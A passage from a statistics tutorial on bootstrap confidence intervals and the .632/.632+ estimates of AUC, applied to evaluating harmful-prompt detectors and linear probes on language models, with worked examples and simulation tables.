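2. Compute both AUCs on the drawn items and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Phalod does this, without stratification, to test whether a language model's check of its own answer predicts errors better than the probability the model gave that answer. Resampling separately for each detector would ignore the correlation. The DeLong method also has a paired version, which subtracts the second detector's share from the first's for each item and uses these differences in the variance formula in place of the shares.

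*AERIC* shows why two separate intervals don't settle a comparison. On harmful advice, its monitor had an AUC of 0.858, with an interval from 0.822 to 0.893. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks text as another model writes it, had an AUC of 0.822 on the same rows, with an interval from 0.783 to 0.858. The intervals overlap over much of their length, and their widths imply standard errors of about 0.018 and 0.019. If the two AUCs were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference of 0.036 would run from −0.016 to 0.088, and the monitor's lead could be due to chance. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval would run from 0.003 to 0.069, which would support a real lead. Estimating the actual correlation requires both models' scores on each row.

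Pairing can also reduce the number of labels needed. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a team needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each detector to have an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.825. That figure assumes a separate test set for each detector, and they warn against using it for paired data, where the test is more powerful. Pairing doesn't solve the problem of perfect separation, however. If both detectors have an AUC of 1.0 on the test set, every bootstrap difference is zero, even though the detectors could differ by a lot on harmful prompts outside the set.

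### What a published interval holds fixed

All of these intervals treat the detector, the labels and the source of the items as fixed. The intervals in *AERIC* also treat the language model whose activations the monitor reads as fixed. Switching that model from Qwen to Gemma lowers the AUC on harmful advice from 0.858 to 0.829, but changes the AUC on unsafe dialogue, the paper's other test set, by only 0.004. A team planning to use such a monitor on a third model can't estimate the likely effect of the switch from the interval for either test set.

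*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case, although its detector looks for wrong answers rather than harmful ones. The detector takes a question and a language model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. On 1,953 held-out answers its AUC is 0.863, with a 95% BCa interval from 0.847 to 0.879 based on 2,000 bootstrap draws. The paper compares the detector with other methods using the paired DeLong test. The interval is narrow because the test set is large, but the held-out answers come from the same seven language models as the training answers. On thirteen other models, the mean AUC is 0.814, well below the interval's lower limit.

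The interval is a sound measure of how much the AUC would change with another sample of answers from those seven models. Drawing more answers from them would make it narrower without bringing it any closer to 0.814. It may be slightly too narrow even for this purpose if several models answered the same test question and the bootstrap drew their answers separately. Related harmful prompts cause the same problem, and the remedy is to resample whole prompt families.

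## Building the .632+ estimate of AUC

The .632+ estimate is a weighted average of the apparent AUC, which is too high, and the out-of-bag AUC, which is usually too low. The argument for its weights is too loose to justify three decimal places, and one published version of the formula can give a useless detector a moderately high AUC.

### Where 0.632 comes from

A bootstrap sample of $n$ items takes $n$ draws with replacement. One draw misses a particular item with probability $1-1/n$, so all $n$ draws miss it with probability

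$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\approx e^{-1}=0.368$$

On average, a bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct items in the original data. This approximation is good even for small sets. The exact share is 67.2% for 5 items and 64.2% for 20. A stratified bootstrap sample from 20 positives and 1,000 negatives contains about 13 distinct positives and 632 distinct negatives, many of them more than once, and leaves out about 7 positives and 368 negatives.

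The most common bootstrap correction in clinical research is Harrell's bias correction, described in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021). The analyst refits the model on each bootstrap sample, measures its AUC on both that sample and the original data, and subtracts the average difference from the apparent AUC. This method does not score the left-out items separately. About 63.2% of the original items are also in the bootstrap sample, so the AUC on the original data is too high as well.

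Harrell's correction can be far off when a classifier memorises its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar training item, so it makes no errors on the items it trained on. If the labels are random, its true error rate is 50%. Each refitted classifier correctly labels the 63.2% of the original data that it trained on and mislabels half of the rest, so its error rate on the original data is 18%. Since the apparent error rate is zero, Harrell's correction gives an estimate of 18%.

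### Efron's distance argument

Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, tested each refitted classifier only on the items that its bootstrap sample left out, and then averaged the result with the apparent error rate:

$$e_{.632}=0.368\,e_{\text{app}}+0.632\,e_{\text{oob}}$$

His reason for these weights is that classifiers tend to do worse on items that are unlike their training data. The apparent error rate is measured on the training items themselves, which are at distance zero, while a new item usually lies some way from the nearest training item. The out-of-bag error rate is measured on items left out of a bootstrap sample, which usually lie further from the nearest training item than a new item would, because the sample has fewer distinct items than the full training set.

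Efron measures the distance from a test item to the training items as a probability. He draws a neighbourhood around each training item, just large enough to reach the test item, and defines the distance $\Delta$ as the share of the population inside the smallest of these neighbourhoods. $\Delta$ averages about $1/n$ for a new item. The average rises to about $1/(0.632n)$ for a left-out item, since the bootstrap sample it was left out of has only about $0.632n$ distinct items.

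Now suppose that the error rate rises in a straight line, $e_{\text{app}}+\beta\Delta$. On average it is $e_{\text{app}}+\beta/n$ for new items and $e_{\text{app}}+\beta/(0.632n)$ for left-out items. The increase for new items is 0.632 times the increase for left-out items:

$$e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{app}}\approx 0.632\,(e_{\text{oob}}-e_{\text{app}})$$

Adding $e_{\text{app}}$ to both sides gives the .632 formula. The weight is the fraction of the gap between the two measured error rates that the team should add to the apparent error rate.

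This requires the error rate to rise linearly with distance from a real training set, and to rise the same way with distance from a bootstrap sample. The estimate clearly performed best in Efron's five simulated experiments, which had 14 or 20 items each, but he wrote that "the motivation is weak" and that its success might have been a fluke.

A sample with 63.2% of the distinct items also may not train a classifier as well as 63.2% of the data would. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, report that the out-of-bag error rate closely matches that of a classifier trained on half the data. In Yousef's simulations of AUC, the equivalent training set was between 50% and 63.2% of the data. If the figure were 50%, the same straight-line reasoning would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

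### Letting the weight grow with overfitting

The .632 rule fails on the nearest-neighbour classifier with random labels, though less badly than Harrell's correction. The apparent error rate is 0% and the out-of-bag error rate is 50%, which is also the true rate, but the rule gives 31.6%. Efron's 1983 experiments did not include classifiers that overfit this much. Efron and Tibshirani credit the counterexample to Breiman and colleagues, who published it in 1984.

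Their repair starts from the no-information error rate $\gamma$, the error rate that the classifier would have if the labels were unrelated to the items. However far a test item is from the training data, the expected error rate should not go above $\gamma$. They therefore replace the straight line with a curve that levels off there:

$$e(\Delta)=\gamma-(\gamma-e_{\text{app}})\,e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

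Distances roughly follow an exponential distribution, so averaging this curve over them is easy. Write $b$ for $\beta/n$. For new items, the average error rate lies a fraction $b/(1+b)$ of the way from $e_{\text{app}}$ to $\gamma$. For left-out items, the fraction is $b/(0.632+b)$. A team can measure the fraction for left-out items, and this is the relative overfitting rate:

$$R=\frac{e_{\text{oob}}-e_{\text{app}}}{\gamma-e_{\text{app}}}=\frac{b}{0.632+b}$$

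Solving for $b$ and substituting it into the fraction for new items gives

$$\frac{b}{1+b}=\frac{0.632\,R}{1-0.368\,R}$$

The estimate should therefore add to the apparent error rate a share $w$ of the measured gap, where

$$w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368\,R}$$

With no overfitting, $R$ is 0 and $w$ is 0.632, as in the .632 rule. When the classifier does no better on left-out items than it would with meaningless labels, $R$ and $w$ are both 1, and the estimate no longer uses the apparent error rate.

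Efron and Tibshirani call this only a "plausibility argument". They consider the assumption that one curve describes both bootstrap samples and real training sets especially open to criticism. Their plots do support the change of curve. For a linear classifier, the error rate rose with distance in roughly a straight line. For nearest neighbours, it rose steeply from zero and then bent sharply, which a straight line can't match.

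### The formula for AUC

A good detector has a low error rate but a high AUC, so the gap changes sign. With $A$ for AUC, the formulas become

$$A_{.632}=0.368\,A_{\text{app}}+0.632\,A_{\text{oob}}$$

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{app}}-A_{\text{oob}}}{A_{\text{app}}-0.5},\qquad w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368\,R},\qquad A_{.632+}=(1-w)\,A_{\text{app}}+w\,A_{\text{oob}}$$

The no-information value is exactly 0.5. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, positives and negatives have the same score distribution, so a positive is as likely to score above a negative as below it, and ties count half. Yousef proves this from the ROC curve. Pairing every score with every label makes the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate equal at every threshold, so the curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5.

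The no-information value is simpler for AUC than for error rates, where it depends on how many items are in each class and how many the classifier flags. With 20 positives among 1,020 items and a classifier that flags 20 items, the no-information error rate $\gamma$ is only 3.8%. Iba and colleagues use 0.5 as the no-information AUC, though they mention that it could also be found by shuffling the labels.

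The distance argument carries over less neatly to AUC because it concerns one test item at one distance from the training data, whereas each comparison in an AUC involves a positive and a negative at different distances. Yousef borrows the weights from error rates by analogy, so the case for using them with AUC rests mainly on simulations.

The full procedure is:

1. Fit the detector to all the items and compute the apparent AUC.
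2. Draw a stratified bootstrap sample.
3. Repeat the entire building procedure on that sample.
4. Score the left-out positives and negatives with the refitted detector and compare them in pairs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the results to get the out-of-bag AUC.
6. Compute $R$, then $w$, then the weighted average.

For step 3, Iba and colleagues repeated variable selection and penalty tuning in every resample. If the tuning uses cross-validation, all copies of a repeated item should go into the same fold. Otherwise the tuning will test the detector on items it trained on and favour penalties that are too weak. Once the out-of-bag AUC is available, the .632+ estimate needs no further refitting.

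### Worked examples

Suppose a probe has an apparent AUC of 0.99 and an out-of-bag AUC of 0.85. The .632 estimate is 0.368 × 0.99 + 0.632 × 0.85 = 0.902. For the .632+ estimate, the relative overfitting rate is 0.14 / 0.49 = 0.286, so the weight is 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × 0.286) = 0.706. The .632+ estimate is therefore 0.294 × 0.99 + 0.706 × 0.85 = 0.891, about 0.01 lower than the .632 estimate.

With milder overfitting, the .632 and .632+ estimates are almost the same. Iba and colleagues fitted a 17-variable logistic regression to 2,188 heart-attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. The apparent AUC was 0.832, the .632 estimate was 0.811, and the .632+ estimate was 0.810.

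Suppose a detector memorises its training items and is useless on new ones, with an apparent AUC of 1.0 and an out-of-bag AUC of 0.5. The .632 estimate is 0.368 + 0.316 = 0.684, which a reader could easily mistake for a weak but real signal. For the .632+ estimate, $R$ = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and $w$ = 0.632 / 0.632 = 1, so the result is 0.5.

When the apparent AUC is 1.0, as it often is for probes, the two estimates depend only on the out-of-bag AUC:

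| Out-of-bag AUC | $R$ | Weight $w$ | .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.682 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.741 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.757 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.747 | 0.642 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.500 |

For such a probe, the .632+ estimate is the out-of-bag AUC plus an increase that depends only on that AUC, about 0.03 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.80. The increase is meant to make up for the distinct items missing from each bootstrap sample. Whether it is the right size depends on how quickly the probe improves with more examples, which can't be inferred from an apparent AUC of 1.0. If the probe has stopped improving, the out-of-bag AUC is already about right and the .632+ estimate is too high. If every new harmful prompt still helps a lot, the increase may be too small. Reporting the out-of-bag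 AUC alongside the .632+ estimate lets readers see how much the formula added.

### When the out-of-bag AUC falls below 0.5

With few positives, a weak detector can easily have an out-of-bag AUC below 0.5 by chance. In Yousef's simulations with the smallest training sets, the out-of-bag AUC averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so about one dataset in six would fall below 0.5. When the out-of-bag AUC is below 0.5, the formula for $R$ gives a value above 1, and the software needs a rule for handling it.

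In the 1997 paper, Efron and Tibshirani cap the out-of-bag error rate at the no-information value. When the classifier looks worse than chance, the cap keeps $R$ at 1 and the estimate at or near 50%. Their tables confirm this. In two simulations of nearest neighbours with random labels, the out-of-bag error rate averaged 49% and 51%, so it must have been above the no-information value in a large share of the datasets. Yet the average $R$ was 0.92 in one simulation and 0.95 in the other. A rule that set $R$ to 0 in those datasets would have given much lower averages.

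Yousef's version for AUC, as printed, does set $R$ to 0 in this situation. It uses the formula for $R$ only when the apparent AUC is above the out-of-bag AUC and the out-of-bag AUC is above 0.5. In all other cases $R$ is 0, and with $R$ at 0 the .632+ estimate goes back to the .632 estimate. For a detector with an apparent AUC of 1.0, the results are:

| Out-of-bag AUC | .632+ with Yousef's printed rule | .632+ with $R$ capped at 1 |
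|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| 0.51 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| 0.49 | 0.678 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.621 | 0.500 |

Under the printed rule, a detector's .632+ estimate rises by 0.16 when its out-of-bag AUC falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The useless memorising detector, with an out-of-bag AUC of exactly 0.5, gets 0.684 again, which is the failure the .632+ rule was supposed to fix. Yousef prints the same condition when restating the 1997 rule for error rates, so the condition is probably a copying error and not a deliberate change. It is unclear whether the code behind Yousef's simulations contained it.

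In *A deep learning-based radiomics approach to predict head and neck tumor regression*, Tanaka, Kadoya and colleagues (2022) correctly set $R$ to 1 whenever the out-of-bag AUC is 0.5 or less, and replace any out-of-bag AUC below 0.5 with 0.5. However, they do this separately for each of 1,000 resamples and then average the 1,000 estimates, which can make the final estimate too high. If two resamples give the useless memorising detector out-of-bag AUCs of 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5, and applying the formula to that average gives 0.5. Applying it to each resample turns 0.3 into 0.5 and 0.7 into 0.757, for an average of 0.628. The AUCs of single resamples vary this much when there are few positives, so it is better to average first and apply the limits once.

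A safe implementation replaces the out-of-bag AUC with

$$A'_{\text{oob}}=\max(A_{\text{oob}},\,0.5)$$

and then uses

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{A_{\text{app}}-A'_{\text{oob}}}{A_{\text{app}}-0.5} & \text{if } A_{\text{app}}>A'_{\text{oob}}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$A_{.632+}=(1-w)\,A_{\text{app}}+w\,A'_{\text{oob}}$$

The condition keeps $R$ between 0 and 1 and prevents division by zero. The final average must also use the limited value $A'_{\text{oob}}$. Yousef writes the estimate as the .632 estimate plus an adjustment and uses the limited value only in the adjustment. Correcting only $R$ in that formula would turn an out-of-bag AUC of 0.40 into 0.437 instead of 0.5.

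The limit makes the average estimate for a useless detector slightly too favourable, because chance pushes the out-of-bag AUC above 0.5 about as often as below it and the limit removes only the low values. Efron and Tibshirani saw this with error rates, where the .632+ estimate averaged 44% in one of the nearest-neighbour simulations with random labels. They accepted the bias because the limit nearly always brought the estimate for an individual dataset closer to the truth. An out-of-bag AUC far below 0.5 may point to reversed labels or a bug, which is another reason to report it without the limit.

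### Averaging by resample or by pair

Step 5 of the procedure says to average the results, and there are two ways to do so. Averaging by resample means computing one AUC from the left-out items of each resample and taking the mean of these AUCs. Averaging by pair means taking one positive and one negative, finding all the resamples that left out both, and computing how often the positive scored higher in them. The mean of this share over all pairs is the leave-pair-out bootstrap:

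$$A_{\text{LPO}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_b I_i^b\,J_j^b\,\psi(s_i^b,t_j^b)}{\sum_b I_i^b\,J_j^b}$$

Here $s_i^b$ and $t_j^b$ are the scores from the detector fitted to resample $b$. The indicator $I_i^b$ is 1 if that resample left out positive $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $J_j^b$ is the same indicator for negative $j$. As before, $\psi$ is 1, ½ or 0 for each comparison. Leave-pair-out cross-validation, despite its similar name, fits a single detector for each pair, to all the other items.

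Averaging by resample and averaging by pair use the same comparisons but weight them differently. Suppose that one resample leaves out one positive and has an AUC of 1.0, while another leaves out three positives and has an AUC of 0.6, with the same number of left-out negatives in each. The mean by resample is 0.8. If each comparison counts equally, the mean is 0.7, because three quarters of the comparisons come from the resample with the lower AUC. With many resamples, averaging by pair gives the same result as counting each comparison equally.

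Yousef found that the two averages are very similar. They can differ a little when positives are very scarce, because a resample that leaves out more positives also trains on fewer distinct ones. With five positives, the refitted detectors are trained on a mean of 3.3 distinct positives in the average by resample and 3.05 in the average by pair, so the average by pair will usually be slightly lower. Yousef (2019) warns in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator* that practitioners often mistakenly treat variants that differ only in the order of averaging as equal.

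The main advantage of averaging by pair is that it makes the statistic smooth, meaning that a small change in the data produces a small change in the statistic. Yousef illustrates this with a classifier that separates two classes of points with a straight line. As a test point moves, a single classifier's label for it stays the same until the point crosses the line, and then the label flips. A thousand refitted classifiers have slightly different lines. The point crosses them one after another, so its average label changes gradually.

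The leave-pair-out bootstrap first averages each pair's result over many refitted detectors, and this inner average changes gradually. The average by resample starts from the AUC of a single refitted detector, which jumps, although the overall average is still nearly smooth. The standard method for estimating variance from resamples already drawn differentiates the innermost quantity, so it applies to the leave-pair-out bootstrap but not to the average by resample. It does not apply directly to the .632 or .632+ estimates either, because both include the apparent AUC, which also jumps.

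Teams that want a standard error should therefore store the score of every left-out item in every resample, not just one AUC per resample. For 1,020 items and 1,000 resamples, this is fewer than 400,000 numbers.

### With only a handful of positives

Stratified sampling guarantees positives to train on but does not guarantee any to test on. With five positives, a resample contains all five with probability $5!/5^5$, or 3.8%, and then it leaves none out. The full distribution is:

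| Positives left out (of 5) | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 38.4% |
| 2 | 48.0% |
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

When a resample leaves out no positives, its out-of-bag AUC is undefined. Code that averages by resample should skip it and draw another. If the code records a zero instead, an out-of-bag AUC of 0.85 becomes 0.82. Averaging by pair needs no such check, because such a resample adds nothing to either sum. The probability of drawing one falls quickly as the number of positives grows, from 22% with three positives to 1.5% with six and 0.04% with ten.

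Drawing resamples from the pooled items makes things worse. With five positives among 1,005 items, about 10% of pooled resamples contain all five positives and leave none to test on. Another 0.7% contain no positives, so the classifier can't be fit.

Almost 10% of the stratified resamples from five positives contain only one or two distinct harmful prompts. Detectors trained on these resamples may have little in common with the one the team plans to use, but they still count towards the out-of-bag AUC. Another 38% of resamples leave out only one harmful prompt, so the AUC for each of them rests on a single positive. These problems are not coding errors, and drawing more resamples does not fix them.

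Refits can also fail. Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution when some set of weights separates the classes perfectly, and this is more likely in a bootstrap sample because it has fewer distinct items. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, calculated that the refits would have a solution in only 38 of 48 large-sample settings with 5 to 50 patients per predictor. Discarding failed refits is not a good fix, because they are not a random subset but come from the samples where the classes were easiest to separate. A penalty on large weights avoids the problem, provided the final detector uses the same penalty.

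### How many resamples

A resample leaves out any given positive or any given negative with probability 0.368 each, so it leaves out both with probability 0.368², or about 13.5%. For 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the exact figure is 13.2%. With 50 resamples, each pair gets about seven comparisons on average, and about 17 of the 20,000 pairs get none. The average rises to about 26 comparisons with 200 resamples and about 130 with 1,000.

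The published numbers of resamples vary widely. Efron considered 25 to 200 adequate. Efron and Tibshirani used 50, Yousef 100, Tanaka and colleagues 1,000, and Iba and colleagues 2,000. Efron and Tibshirani checked their choice by separating two sources of variation in the out-of-bag error rate. The choice of training data contributed a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the random choice of 50 resamples about 0.02. Eliminating the variation from resampling would have reduced the total standard deviation only from 0.100 to 0.098.

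That is a good reason to stop at 50 when the aim is a single estimate and each refit is slow, but it is a weaker reason when a team compares probes. With a standard deviation of 0.02 from the resampling alone, two runs on the same data with different random seeds would typically differ by almost 0.03, which could reverse the ranking of two similar probes. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of resamples, to about 0.0045 at 1,000. Probes are quick to refit, so 1,000 is a reasonable default. All the probes in a comparison should use the same resamples.

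Drawing more resamples reduces the random error from resampling, but it does not remove any bias in the estimate. Park and Lee prove that the out-of-bag and .632 estimates can stay biased even in very large samples. Their proof covers logistic regression without a penalty, when the predictors are normally distributed and their number grows in proportion to the number of items. One cause of the bias is that each refit estimates the same number of coefficients from only about 63.2% of the distinct items. A probe with two coefficients and 20 positives has 10 positives per coefficient, but its refits have only about 6.4 distinct ones.

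## How biased and how variable the .632+ estimate is

For classifiers with a few features, the .632+ estimate of AUC is nearly unbiased, but with 20 positives and 20 negatives it is typically off by about 0.09. For a probe with thousands of weights, the estimate can be clearly too low or too high, and the formula doesn't show which.

### Three sources of bias

Yousef drew two classes of normally distributed data with five features, trained a classifier on them and measured its true AUC on 1,000 new cases per class. The simulation repeated this for 1,000 training sets at each of ten sizes. The paper doesn't state whether a size of 20 means 20 items per class or 20 in all, but the scatter of the estimates is about what 20 per class would give. The averages at four of the sizes were:

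| Size | True AUC | Apparent | Out-of-bag | .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.618 | 0.890 | 0.591 | 0.701 | 0.643 |
| 40 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.624 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.697 | 0.777 | 0.674 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| 200 | 0.714 | 0.757 | 0.699 | 0.721 | 0.717 |

At size 20 the .632+ estimate is 0.025 too high on average, and this error has three parts. The out-of-bag AUC is 0.027 too low, because the refitted detectors see fewer distinct items. Sahiner, Chan and Hadjiiski found the same pessimism in computer-aided diagnosis in 2008, according to Yousef. The formula gives the apparent AUC a weight of about 12%, which adds 0.036. These two parts alone would bring the estimate to 0.627. The remaining 0.016 comes mostly from the roughly one dataset in six whose out-of-bag AUC is below 0.5, where the software has to apply a special rule.

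That last part is probably avoidable. As the previous section explained, Yousef's printed rule sets the relative overfitting rate to 0 in such datasets when it should be 1. If the out-of-bag AUCs are roughly normally distributed, the correct rule would give an average of about 0.63 and the printed rule about 0.645. The reported average is 0.643, which suggests that the simulation code contained the misprint. A correct implementation would be less biased than the table shows at the smallest sizes, though its estimates would probably vary somewhat more.

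Even a correct limit at 0.5 pushes estimates up when the detector is close to useless. Iba and colleagues saw this with a method that keeps only statistically significant predictors. With three positives per candidate predictor, it sometimes produced models barely better than chance, and the .632+ estimate was about 0.02 too high.

By size 100 the special rule hardly matters. The out-of-bag AUC is 0.023 too low, the apparent AUC adds 0.028, and the total error is 0.004. The .632+ estimate is nearly unbiased here because two errors with different causes happen to nearly cancel, which they may not do with another kind of classifier.

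Another of Yousef's simulations shows how much the first error depends on the classifier. It compared a linear classifier with a quadratic one, which has more coefficients to estimate, using 20 items per class and four features. The true AUC averaged 0.771 for the linear classifier and 0.716 for the quadratic one, a difference of 0.054. The leave-pair-out bootstrap gave averages of 0.744 and 0.668, a difference of 0.076. It exaggerated the linear classifier's advantage because losing a third of the distinct items lowered the quadratic classifier's AUC more. Ranking probe designs by out-of-bag AUC would probably favour simple designs in the same way. The estimated difference also had a standard deviation of 0.053, so it would have put the wrong classifier first in roughly one dataset in twelve.

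### Typical error with few features

The best-known evidence for the .632+ rule comes from 24 experiments in which Efron and Tibshirani estimated error rates. The training sets had 14 to 100 items and fewer than 20 features. The classifiers included linear discriminants, nearest neighbours and decision trees. Nineteen experiments used artificial data, and in seven of those the labels were unrelated to the features. The other five used real data on vehicles, breast cancer and soybeans.

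The experiments compared .632+ with leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a classifier on each item after training it on all the others. The median ratio of .632+'s root mean squared error to cross-validation's was 0.78. Most of the gain comes from averaging each item's result over many refitted classifiers. The standard deviation of the out-of-bag error rate alone was a median of 21% lower than cross-validation's, which Efron and Tibshirani equate with a 60% larger training set. But part of the gain comes from cutting estimates off at the no-information value, especially in the seven experiments with meaningless labels. The same cut-off would also make cross-validation more accurate, but would add some bias.

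The .632+ weighting itself added little. Yousef averaged the root mean squared errors over the 24 experiments and got 0.081 for .632+, 0.083 for the out-of-bag error rate and 0.101 for .632. In the AUC simulation, the gap was slightly wider at small sizes:

| Size | RMSE, out-of-bag | RMSE, .632 | RMSE, .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.091 |
| 40 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
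| 200 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.028 |

At sample sizes of 50 and above, the simpler .632 estimate was slightly more accurate than .632+. At size 20, .632+ has a bias of 0.025, which accounts for less than a tenth of its mean squared error. The rest is variance, and no choice of weights would reduce it much.

Iba and colleagues tested conditions closer to those a safety team faces, with rare positives and penalised fitting. They simulated 80 scenarios based on the heart-attack data, with 8 or 17 predictors, 3 to 40 events per variable, and positives making up between a half and a sixteenth of the patients. In each scenario they generated 2,000 datasets, fitted logistic regressions in seven ways and measured the true AUC on 500,000 new patients. With at least 10 events per variable, Harrell's correction, .632 and .632+ all worked well and gave similar results.

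The estimates differed when there were three events per variable. In one such scenario, with 8 predictors, 24 positives and 360 negatives, the .632+ estimate was 0.02 too low for ordinary logistic regression and 0.01 too low for ridge, lasso and elastic net, which penalise large weights. Harrell's correction and .632 were too high by 0.01 or less. The paper's explanation for the low .632+ values is that the relative overfitting rate comes out too high when positives are rare, so the formula gives the apparent AUC too little weight.

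With 24 positives and 24 negatives, the order changed. Harrell's correction and .632 were 0.03 to 0.04 too high, while .632+ had almost no bias under the three penalised methods. But .632+ was not more accurate. For the penalised models with 8 predictors and three or five events per variable, its RMSE was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for Harrell's correction and .632. With rare positives and three events per variable, the RMSE was 0.06 to 0.07 for .632+ and 0.05 for the other two.

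Iba and colleagues attribute the variability of .632+ to how the penalty was chosen. Their software used tenfold cross-validation, which is unstable in small samples, so the amount of overfitting varied a lot between datasets, and the .632+ weight varied with it. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation lowered the RMSE of .632+ but raised that of Harrell's correction. Teams usually fit probes with a penalty, so .632+ may not be the most accurate choice for them even if it has the smallest bias. Fixing the penalty in advance on other data would remove one source of this instability.

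### Weak correlation with the final-detector AUC

Even with a low RMSE, the .632+ estimate can be a poor guide to whether a particular training sample produced a better or worse detector than average. In Yousef's simulation, the correlation between the .632+ estimate and the true AUC of the detector trained on the same data was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the sample size. The correlations for the out-of-bag and .632 estimates were no higher. Efron and Tibshirani also note that none of their methods tracks the true error rate well from one sample to the next.

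We can work out what this means for two teams that follow the same recipe. The expected difference between their true AUCs is the difference between their estimates multiplied by

$$r\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{true}}}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{estimate}}}=0.222\times\frac{0.0434}{0.0858}=0.11$$

where the numbers are for size 20. If one team's .632+ estimate is 0.70 and the other's is 0.60, their detectors' true AUCs will differ by only about 0.01 on average. At size 100 the multiplier is 0.12, so more data barely changes it.

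One reason is that the detector is trained and tested on the same items. Suppose a team's 20 positives include no requests written in cipher, although such requests are common in the population. The detector never learns to recognise them, which lowers its true AUC, but the bootstrap never tests it on them either, so the estimate stays high.

The other reason is that the true AUCs don't vary much. Their standard deviation at size 20 is 0.043, about half the typical error of the estimate. Differences that small would also be hard to detect with a fresh test set of 20 positives and 20 negatives. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.09 for such a test set, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 with the true AUC. With 100 new items per class, the correlation would be about 0.74.

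So the .632+ estimate is mainly informative about the training procedure at a given sample size, even though Efron and Tibshirani designed it to estimate the performance of the classifier in hand. At sample size 20, its RMSE is 0.091 when the target is the final-detector AUC and 0.089 for the average-procedure AUC. Efron and Tibshirani found a similar pattern with error rates. Their median ratio to cross-validation improved from 0.78 to 0.72 when they changed the target from the particular classifier's error rate to the average error rate.

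Yousef adds that the average may be what many users need, because they will retrain the classifier as more data arrive. That is true of a team that refits its probe every month, but it is less help to someone who has to approve one probe today. A .632+ estimate of 0.90 means that probes built this way from this many examples tend to have an AUC around 0.90. The estimate is almost no use for detecting whether this probe is worse than most. To check that, the approver would need to collect new positives and test the finished probe on them.

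### Probes with thousands of weights

None of these studies of AUC tested conditions close to those of a linear probe on a language model. The table gives the smallest number of positives per feature in each study, assuming that each class in Yousef's simulation had 20 cases.

| Study | Measure | Fewest positives per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Iba and colleagues | AUC | 3 |
| Yousef | AUC | 4 |
| Efron and Tibshirani, two-class experiments | Error rate | about 0.6 |
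| A probe with 3,584 weights and 20 positives | – | 0.006 |

The lowest ratio in the study by Iba and colleagues is more than 500 times the probe's. A penalty on the probe's weights makes the comparison less extreme, because the weights can no longer vary freely. But the probe will still usually separate its training data perfectly, which changes how the .632+ formula behaves.

As the previous section's table showed, the .632+ estimate depends only on the out-of-bag AUC when the apparent AUC is 1. The relative overfitting rate is then $R=2(1-A_{\text{oob}})$, and the formula becomes

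$$1-A_{.632+}=\frac{0.632\,(1-A_{\text{oob}})}{0.264+0.736\,A_{\text{oob}}}$$

for any out-of-bag AUC of at least 0.5. The increase is largest when the out-of-bag AUC is about 0.72, and even there it is less than 0.06.

The formula also changes how much the estimate varies between datasets, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. If the out-of-bag AUCs of two datasets differ by 0.010, their .632+ estimates differ by 0.007 when the AUCs are around 0.90 and by 0.013 when they are around 0.60. A .632+ estimate near the top of the range therefore looks more stable than the out-of-bag AUC it came from.

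The increase implies a particular learning curve, or relationship between performance and the number of training examples. The formula raises an out-of-bag AUC of 0.90 to 0.932, which cuts the distance from a perfect AUC by 32%, from 0.10 to 0.068. If the refitted probes perform like probes trained on 63.2% of the data, and this distance falls as a power of the number of examples, then doubling the number of examples would cut the distance by 44%.

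Real probes may learn far more slowly. Wu and Wei's curve for an all-layer truthfulness probe, mentioned earlier, implies that doubling the training data closes only about 11% of the gap to a perfect score. At that rate, an out-of-bag AUC of 0.90 would correspond to about 0.907 on the full data, and the .632+ estimate would be 0.025 too high. The comparison is loose, because a probe with 20 positives is much earlier on its curve and may well be improving faster. But it shows that the rate of improvement implied by .632+ can be badly wrong.

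Nearest-neighbour classifiers are a direct test of the formula, because their apparent error rate is also always zero. When the classes are about equal in size, their no-information error rate is about 50%, and the .632+ formula for error rates becomes the one above, with the error rate in place of 1 − AUC. Efron and Tibshirani tested such classifiers with a few features. Jiang and Simon, in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, tested them on simulated data with 800 genes, 16 of which differed between the classes. In every refit, they first selected the 10 genes that best separated the classes.

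| Training set | True error | Out-of-bag | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 items, 5 features | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.257 |
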